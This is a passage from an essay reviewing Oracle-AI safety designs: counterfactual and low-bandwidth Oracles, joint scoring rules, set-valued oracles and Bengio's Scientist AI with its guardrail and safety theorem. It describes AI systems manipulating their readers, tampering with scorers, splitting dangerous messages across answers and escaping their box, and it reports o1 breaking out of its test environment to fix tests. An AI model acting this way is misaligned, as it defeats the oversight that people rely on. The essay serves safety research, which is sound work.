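4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits until the value of $F$ is known and pays the Oracle $-(F-o)^2$.

Write $E$ for the erasure. The expected reward is

$$P(E)\cdot\Big[-\text{Var}(F \mid E) - \big(\mathbb{E}[F \mid E] - o\big)^2\Big].$$

Since nobody reads $o$ when $E$ happens, neither the variance nor the expected value inside the brackets depends on $o$, and the factor $P(E)$ doesn't change which answer is best. The Oracle does best by reporting $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the expected value of $F$ given that nobody reads the answer. People read this answer in every episode without an erasure. The idea goes back to *Thinking inside the box*, which discussed an Oracle indifferent to whether anyone reads its output.

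Armstrong and O'Rourke model the worst case, an arbitrarily intelligent reward-maximizer with at least one possible output that would lead people to release it. An ordinary Oracle that got the highest reward for escaping would choose that output. A counterfactual Oracle gains nothing from it, because its reward is zero whenever someone reads its output.

The random draw needs protection from the Oracle. Under this scoring rule, the Oracle's score is at most zero in an episode with an erasure and exactly zero in an episode without one, so an Oracle that could influence the draw would do best by preventing erasures.

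To illustrate the design, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the prediction, company number $i$ earns $26-i$. If people read it, the company earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of the published prediction. The network learned only from predictions that were erased before anyone read them. Its error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones.

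If a company would earn 6 when nobody reads the prediction, the trained network predicts 6, and after publication the company earns $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.8$. A published prediction $x$ would come true only if $x = 4.2 + 0.6x$, which gives $x = 10.5$. The counterfactual Oracle's answer is therefore well below both the actual profit and the prediction that would have come true. Across all 26 companies, the formula implies a mean squared error of about 19 on published predictions, which is a root-mean-square error of roughly 4.4 units of profit.

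The experiment confirms that a network trained on cases where no one read its prediction learns the values that occur in those cases. It provides little evidence about manipulation, because a network this small, which outputs one number per company, could hardly have manipulated anyone.

The same paper describes a low-bandwidth Oracle, which must choose its answer from a short list that people have judged safe, such as "yes" and "no". People always read this answer, so it can still be self-fulfilling, but a machine limited to one word can do little to persuade them. People can easily exceed this limit by accident. If they trust any message of up to 5 bits and ask two Oracles for half each of a 10-bit answer, the Oracles together choose among 1,024 messages that nobody has checked. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want the first Oracle's reward settled before anyone runs the second.

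### How the designs fare against the 2008 post

Both designs give the Oracle a goal, so the no-goals argument that opens *Dreams of Friendliness* doesn't apply to them. The counterfactual Oracle also improves on a proposal that Yudkowsky rebutted there, which was to give the AI an infinite penalty for any effect on the world except through its answers. That penalty required somebody to define which effects count. Armstrong's design needs no definition of manipulation, because the reward is zero whatever the answer does to its readers.

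But it deals only with effects that pass through a reader. During an erasure, the reward depends on $F$ and the automatic scorer, so an Oracle that could influence either one without a reader would gain reward by tampering with it. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the box is perfect and that nothing can manipulate the scorer. Yudkowsky's doubts about sealing off a physical machine apply to both assumptions.

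The scorer also restricts what people can ask. A question like "will this medical treatment work?" gets a useful answer only if, after an erasure, somebody tests the treatment and the automatic system can read the result. The design avoids Yudkowsky's objection only because it can't handle the question he called FAI-complete, which asks for the code of an AI that always does the right thing. Nobody knows how to program a scorer for that question.

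The Oracle must also maximize only its reward for the current episode. If it maximized its total reward over many questions, it could use one answer to make the next question easier, or spread a dangerous message over several harmless-looking answers.

Even if all of this works, the answer may not be safe to act on. An accurate forecast of which power station will fail next winter is useful to both an engineer and a saboteur, and the Oracle earns the same reward whoever uses it. Yudkowsky's complaint that the users have to foresee the consequences still applies.

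Everitt and colleagues show with a causal diagram that the incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions disappears when the actual world has no influence on the reward. But this describes a machine that maximizes the reward as its designers wrote it, and a further objection is that training may not produce such a machine. In comments under Stuart Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), Evan Hubinger, the first author of the mesa-optimization paper, argued that most optimizers produced by training would optimize for more than the erased cases. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, wrote that "manipulation doesn't help to get a high reward" doesn't imply that the trained model won't manipulate, and that one has to show that training will find a model that doesn't.

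Their objection is sound, and it applies to most arguments from incentives, including arguments that a predictor *will* manipulate people. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson 2024) lists several ways a predictor might come to exploit its influence without anyone training it to. It might search over possible predictions for the one with the best expected score. It might also learn from purely historical data and then keep pursuing accuracy in a setting where it knows that people will read its output. These are possibilities rather than findings, and the second closely resembles the story that the critic of predictors in the previous section could not make convincing.

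### Finding questions to ask

Each erasure throws away an answer that people wanted. If erasures happen once in a thousand questions, the Oracle gets one scored example for every 999 answers people read. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) avoids losing answers by having erasures happen only inside the machine's model of the world. The Oracle works out what would happen if people saw a blank screen, picks the answer that best predicts that imagined world, and displays it in the real one.

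This removes the waste but creates a learning problem. The machine must predict how people behave when they see a blank screen, but it has no records of that happening. Holtman suggests using records of times when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which told them just as little about the present one. That seems reasonable for share prices, but less so for a question so important that people would react to not getting an answer.

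Neither version works well when there is a second Oracle. If people respond to an erasure by asking another Oracle the same question, the first Oracle's best answer describes a world in which they have read the second one's prediction, so the self-fulfilling effects return.

Armstrong offered a thousand dollars for good questions, to find out how much useful work the designs could do under these limits. *Contest* gives his own example, which is about choosing among a million AI safety projects. People commit in advance that if the Oracle's answer is erased, they will fund two random teams for a year and compare the results. They then ask the Oracle to predict which team would beat the others most consistently. Humans can judge the results, as long as they haven't seen the answer.

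The winner for counterfactual Oracles, Wei Dai, proposed similar ways of speeding up human work. One was to ask which posts would be the best on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for research discussions, over some future period if nobody saw the Oracle's answer. A program would compare the predicted posts with the real ones. This seems to avoid the need for precise questions, since the Oracle only has to write what researchers would have written anyway. Wei Dai pointed out that the Oracle might produce text that attacks the comparison program.

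In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, posted in June 2020, Armstrong also rewarded the discovery of a flaw. A contestant called cousin_it had suggested that people promise, if an erasure happens, to wait a week and then write the most useful message they can to their past selves. The Oracle would predict the message, so people would in effect receive it a week early. But if the message can include the predictions of later Oracles, information can travel back from much further ahead. If an unFriendly AI takes over at some point in that future, it could write the message, and an Oracle with no bad motives of its own would deliver it accurately.

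In 2008 Yudkowsky had raised nearly the same worry with Legg, when he asked what a passive predictor would print if someone asked about an unFriendly AI. Cousin_it later suggested that after an erasure, people stop using Oracles for a period as long as the erased prediction's range. This would break the chain, but an AI that arose within a single prediction's range could still send its message back one step.

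### Answers for people who will act on them

A forecast that assumes nobody will read it is often what people want. If the Oracle predicts that a dam will burst, they can repair the dam so that the forecast doesn't come true. But someone choosing between actions needs to know what each one would lead to, and asking the Oracle for this creates another form of the incentive to manipulate.

Hudson explains it with a simple case. A decision-maker wants a project to succeed and has two plans, one with a 50% chance of success and one with 25%. The Oracle's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happens. If it reports both chances honestly, people choose the first plan and its expected score is $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. If it claims that the first plan has only a 20% chance, they choose the second, and its expected score rises to about $-0.56$. The Oracle scores higher by steering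 people towards the worse plan because that plan's outcome is easier to predict.

Hudson's remedy is to use two predictors and reward each with its own score minus the other's. A more predictable outcome then raises both scores equally, so neither predictor gains from it. The decision-maker believes the more optimistic report about each plan. If one predictor says 20% and the other honestly says 50%, people still choose the first plan, and the false report scores about 0.22 less than the honest one. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best plan and gets honest predictions about it. The proof assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities, which real ones wouldn't. In a small simulated environment, training on this objective reduced manipulation that models had already learned.

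In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (June 2026), Heitzig objects to asking the counterfactual question of what would happen if nobody read the Oracle's answer. Once you have read the answer, that premise is false, so the answer describes a world you aren't in. Heitzig wants the Oracle to predict what will happen after people read its answer, but several different answers may then come true. If a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, for example, 10%, 80% and 90% might each be correct once announced. An Oracle that picks one sets her company's chances of success, and her question gives it no basis for choosing.

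Heitzig's Oracle therefore reports a set of values. The set must contain exactly the results that could follow if readers took any part of it as the answer and acted on that part. Several sets may qualify, so the Oracle must report the smallest. A theorem about ordered collections of sets guarantees that a smallest one exists, so the rule allows only one report.

For a single number, the result is often simple. Suppose the Oracle may report only intervals, a higher prediction never lowers the outcome, and announcing a range never leads to an outcome outside those that announcing its individual values would produce. The Oracle's answer then runs from the value that would occur if nobody read the prediction to the self-fulfilling value that people would approach by repeatedly publishing the answer and asking again. For Armstrong's company, with an unread profit of 6, the successive values are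 6, 7.8, 8.88 and 9.53, rising towards 10.5, so the Oracle would report "between 6 and 10.5". That interval contains the counterfactual Oracle's answer (6), the profit if people read that answer (7.8), and the prediction that would come true (10.5).

The startup case is harder. In Heitzig's version, the founder's chance is 40% if the Oracle declines to answer, and repeated asking drives it down towards 10%. The smallest set includes 10% but neither 80% nor 90%, although either of those would also come true if announced. Heitzig offers a second rule that includes every self-fulfilling value, which gives a range from 10% to 90%. That answer is unbiased but not very informative, and the 2012 requirement was that an answer be informative as well as true. The designers also have to choose between the two rules, though they can do this openly and in advance.

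Heitzig aims to remove the Oracle's choice but not its influence, so a published range will still move investors. The machine also needs to know how people would have reacted to every answer it might have given, but it can learn from experience only how they reacted to the one it gave. Heitzig lists this as an open question, and it is similar to the problem Holtman met with the blank screen.

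## 2016 to 2026: the move to agents and Bengio's predictor without goals

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) gives two arguments that an Oracle, even a safe and useful one, would lose out to AIs that act for themselves.

The first is economic. A person has to check each answer and act on it, which takes time. If the person takes up half the time that a stock-trading system needs for each decision, no improvement to the AI can make the system more than twice as fast. People may also stop adding much to the decisions. In "advanced chess", a human and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Branwen, teams increasingly won because the human on the opposing team had made a mistake.

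The second reason is that an AI that chooses what to compute and which data to collect should also become more intelligent. Suppose an AI has to find the dose at which a drug becomes toxic, to within a thousandth on a scale from 0 to 1. It needs on the order of 1,000 results if the doses are random, but only ten if it picks each dose to halve the remaining range, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

This is right about experiments, but Branwen counts many things as actions. One is attention, the mechanism by which a neural network weights some parts of its input more than others. Networks that only predict text also learn attention from the prediction task, so an Oracle can have that advantage without acting on anything. In the drug example, Karnofsky's tool could print the next dose to test, but it would then have to wait for someone to test it, which brings back the economic argument.

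That argument has held up well. Companies first sold language models as chatbots that answered questions, and by late 2026 they were also selling agents that could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. So an answer-only AI faces strong commercial pressure. But this doesn't show that an answerer needs goals, because developers built the agents on purpose, by connecting models to tools and training them to complete tasks. In an April 2026 interview, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, recalled that a year or two earlier, models that knew an enormous amount had struggled to navigate a web page. Changing that took a lot of extra training.

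Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a stronger claim in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for their book about the dangers of superintelligence. They say AIs tend to become more driven and behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. One of their examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This is stronger evidence about AIs that developers reward for succeeding at tasks than about a system that never gets such rewards.

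### What answers alone can do

An AI that never becomes an agent can still affect the world through its answers. Branwen points out that Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, only suggests routes, yet so many drivers follow them that the suggestions change the traffic and can make it much worse in some areas. The program has this effect without having it as a goal and without needing to persuade anyone.

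Answers can also change what people believe. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, told 80,000 Hours that AI is becoming very good at persuasion and that whoever controls it will be able to shape public opinion. This fits Yudkowsky's warning that the people who talk to a boxed AI are a weak point, but an AI's ability to persuade people doesn't show whether an Oracle would try to.

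### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio proposed Scientist AI, which is meant to estimate what is true without pursuing goals or preferring any outcome. He founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it.

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into three parts. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal, as a chess engine prefers winning. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. They expect a system to be much less dangerous if it lacks any one of the three, so they try to raise intelligence while limiting the other two.

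Fornasiere and colleagues use "goal" more narrowly than Yudkowsky did in 2008. He counted any powerful search for a rare target as having a goal, which would include a machine that reliably finds accurate probabilities. They count the machine as having a goal only if it prefers some states of the world to others. This is close to Skalse's distinction between searching and steering, but they make it a design requirement.

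The core of the system is the Predictor. It takes a statement $y$ and some context $x$ and estimates the probability that $y$ is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, with an estimate of 0.05. Training pushes the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior,

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n).$$

Here $P_0$ is a broad set of starting probabilities, which might favour short explanations, and $D_n$ is the training data. The posterior comes from reweighting every possible explanation of the world by how well it accounts for the data. Nobody can do this exactly, so a neural network approximates it.

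Ordinary language models learn from text whose writers had purposes, and they learn to imitate those purposes. Branwen took the danger of goals inside a tool more seriously after seeing how well GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text, could play the part of an agent. To keep the Predictor from learning to imitate writers' purposes, LawZero plans to label all the text before training. It will label measurements, program outputs and proven theorems as facts, and nearly everything else as a record that a certain source said something at a certain time. "The Earth is flat" becomes "this website stated in 2025 that the Earth is flat", which can be true even though the Earth is round.

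To explain such a record, the Predictor has to consider whether the claim is true, alongside other explanations such as the writer's beliefs. Bayes' rule shows why repetition needn't convince it. For a claim $X$ and a pile of posts asserting it,

$$\text{odds}(X \mid \text{posts}) = \text{odds}(X) \times \frac{P(\text{posts} \mid X)}{P(\text{posts} \mid \text{not } X)}.$$

If a community would write the same thousand posts whatever shape the Earth had, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posts are no evidence about the Earth's shape. Users phrase their questions in the form reserved for facts, so they should get an estimate of what is true rather than an imitation of what somebody would say.

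The scheme depends on the factual form keeping its ordinary meaning in subjects such as history, where the data contain few established facts. When asked in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025) which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named this one. He has arguments that the meanings won't drift, but he couldn't completely rule out that they would.

### Keeping consequences out of training

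LawZero's other main requirement, which it calls consequence invariance, is that the effects of the Predictor's answers must never influence its updates. Developers may not reward it for what happened after people read an answer, or choose between trained versions by how well they did after release. They fix the data before training starts, and can use later observations only in a new training run, as ordinary records. The critic of the 2022 post about predictors had already shown that training on a fixed record contains no term that rewards changing the world, and LawZero makes this property a requirement.

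*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) also defines it formally. When futures that the starting probabilities treat as equally likely are swapped, the training procedure has to treat a Predictor and its swapped counterpart alike, so it can't favour one of these futures over another. The paper's example is a number that moves left or right at random, with odds that depend partly on the published prediction. A Predictor that obeys the mirror symmetry, which swaps each number with its negative, can't push the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to push equally towards −5. It could still hold the number at 0, which the mirror leaves in place. So this symmetry excludes many hidden preferences, but not all.

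The Predictor may still forecast what its own answers will do. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, an online critique of an earlier version of the plan, objects to the idea of an AI that can predict the world but can't model itself. Armstrong's counterfactual Oracle had a similar limitation, since it describes a world in which nobody reads its answer. In the 2026 design, one asks the Predictor how likely $y$ would be *if* the system released the answer $q$, for different values of $q$. A surrounding program, called the scaffold, then looks for an answer that would remain correct after its release:

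$$q = Q(y \mid x,\ \text{release } q),$$

where $Q$ is the Predictor's estimate. If several answers qualify, the scaffold picks one by an explicit rule, such as least predicted harm. Somebody still has to choose among self-fulfilling answers, but people can inspect the rule. This deals with the objection in principle. In practice, Fornasiere and colleagues call the accurate evaluation of such hypothetical questions an open problem.

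The scaffold also contains a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the procedure a 55% chance of working and estimates a 30% chance that releasing the 55% figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds it.

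Yudkowsky had argued that an Oracle that weighs consequences must care about the same things people do. In Bengio and colleagues' proposal, the designers describe the harm in ordinary language, and if the description is ambiguous, the Predictor's uncertainty should make the guardrail more cautious. Bengio and colleagues admit that a description able to withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They think an imperfect one is good enough, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis. That is plausible as long as nothing is searching for ways around the guardrail, but less plausible if somebody uses it to check the actions of an agent, which might do so.

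### What the safety theorem proves

Even if the posterior is harmless, training passes through many imperfect Predictors on the way to it, and one of them might be dangerous. Yudkowsky raised a version of this worry with Legg in 2008, suggesting that a search for good predictors might find one with goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues respond with a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor.

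They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, with the ideal posterior as the judge of those odds. They then sort all possible Predictors into bands with similar training error. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. Let $C$ be a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band. Then at every step of training,

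$$P(\text{the Predictor is dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

In each band, the dangerous share before training is at most $R$, and training multiplies it by at most $C$, so the share after training is at most $C \times R$. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed $C \times R$ either. With made-up values of $R = 10^{-12}$ and $C = 1{,}000$, the bound is one in a billion. With the same $R$ and $C = 10^{12}$, the bound is 1, which any probability satisfies. The conclusion therefore depends on both numbers being small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either of them directly.

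They expect $R$ to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Their example is a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot gravely harm 100 users, it might have to pass 100 crucial replies to each of them as safe, which makes 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be

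$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}.$$

But the errors wouldn't be independent if they had a common cause. Bengio has made a similar calculation about Go. If one move in a hundred is good, the probability of playing 100 good moves in a row at random is $10^{-200}$. Yet Go programs routinely win, because a single trained network picks every move. A hidden goal in the Predictor would likewise be a common cause of all 10,000 errors.

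The theorem doesn't assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues answer that training needs a signal pointing towards such a rare pattern to find it. Go programs get one from winning, but nothing in the Predictor's training rewards it for letting harm through, and misjudging a risk makes it less accurate. Much the same difficulty applied to the predicted deceiver in the 2022 debate. This is a good reason to expect a modest $C$, but it isn't an estimate of $C$. Bengio and colleagues concede that the bound could become useless if the dangerous errors barely affect the training error. They propose training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar error. Finding many would refute the claim that $R$ is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

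The safety case also requires that nobody chose the data or the starting probabilities to steer later events. The ideal posterior must itself be safe with the guardrail in place. This isn't guaranteed, because many answers that each add an acceptable risk could together add an unacceptable one. And because the risk is calculated from the posterior, it leaves out any hazard that the data contain no evidence of. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

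### Who decides what to investigate

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that a question-answering AI needs a goal to decide what to learn and how to think. The Scientist AI design moves most of these decisions out of the Predictor. People choose the data and write the training procedure, so the Predictor doesn't rewrite itself. The scaffold controls whether the system searches a database or runs a program. A learned component, the generator, proposes intermediate statements that might help answer a question. If two theories fit the past data equally well, Fornasiere and colleagues want the system to average over both, with no drive to find out which is right.

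The generator is the hardest case, because it does choose how to think. Fornasiere and colleagues don't require it to be neutral, since the Predictor checks its proposals. In exact probability theory this would be enough. For any intermediate statement $z$,

$$P(y \mid x) = P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, z) + P(\text{not } z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, \text{not } z),$$

so the answer comes out the same whichever $z$ the generator proposes. A neural network's estimates obey this rule only roughly, and a generator that learned where they break it could shift the answer through its choice of $z$. So the generator's training matters too. For any learned component that picks what to look up, Bengio and colleagues want success to mean better predictions and never an effect in the world.

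By the standards of the 2008 post, this design still has a goal with subgoals. Yudkowsky was right that something has to direct the thinking, but here the aim is accuracy on a fixed set of records. It would take a further argument to show that such a system also has goals for the world.

Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees don't prevent anyone from using the Predictor as part of an agent. A short program that carries out whichever action the Predictor rates best would be enough, like the one Tallinn described in 2011. Bengio now intends to build a careful version. He told 80,000 Hours that the world is demanding agents, which is the pressure Branwen described, and that he hopes to give one the same kind of guarantee. A separately trained agent might find questions that the guardrail gets wrong, so he would train the two together and keep the agent away from cases where the guardrail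 is unsure. The published theorem doesn't cover this, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agents as a direction of current research.

### Misuse, experiments and time

An answer can be true and still be dangerous. The online critique imagines someone who asks how to cure cancer and gets a list of steps that includes building an agent to do it. *Tools want to become agents* gives a reason to expect such answers. The best plan uses the asker's resources as effectively as possible, and the most effective of those resources may be the AI itself. The guardrail should withhold the plan if the Predictor predicts harm, but only while the operator leaves the guardrail on. Bengio accepts this limitation. He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably a more likely catastrophe than an AI escaping control, and he wants international agreements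 to prevent such a seizure.

Another argument in the critique is that nobody can learn causes just by watching, because the same correlation fits several causal explanations, so an AI that runs no experiments would always trail one that does. In the interview, Bengio partly answered this by saying that the training data can include the actions of any person or AI and what followed. That should cover causes that somebody has already tested. Open questions require new experiments, and Bengio would let an agent with a guardrail choose them. He therefore concedes part of Branwen's second argument, but he expects that the Predictor itself will not need agency.

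Cost and timing may be the most serious practical problem. Wiblin reports that critics worry Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. By April 2026 LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy, while the leading companies were together spending hundreds of billions. Bengio expects training to cost about as much as for an ordinary model, because the networks and raw data would be the same. But the guarantee requires training from scratch, so a company that used an equally capable Predictor to guard its existing agent would roughly double its training costs. Bengio also thinks that more structured reasoning could make Scientist AI more capable than current models. Wiblin doubted this, because the companies would then already have good reason to invest in it.

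Bengio's answer on timing is to start with a rougher version. LawZero plans to fine-tune existing models on the relabelled data, which gives up the guarantee but may still make them more honest. It also plans to train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch. It aims to show less deception without a loss of ability at the same size. The 2026 safety paper reports no experiments, so its case is theoretical.
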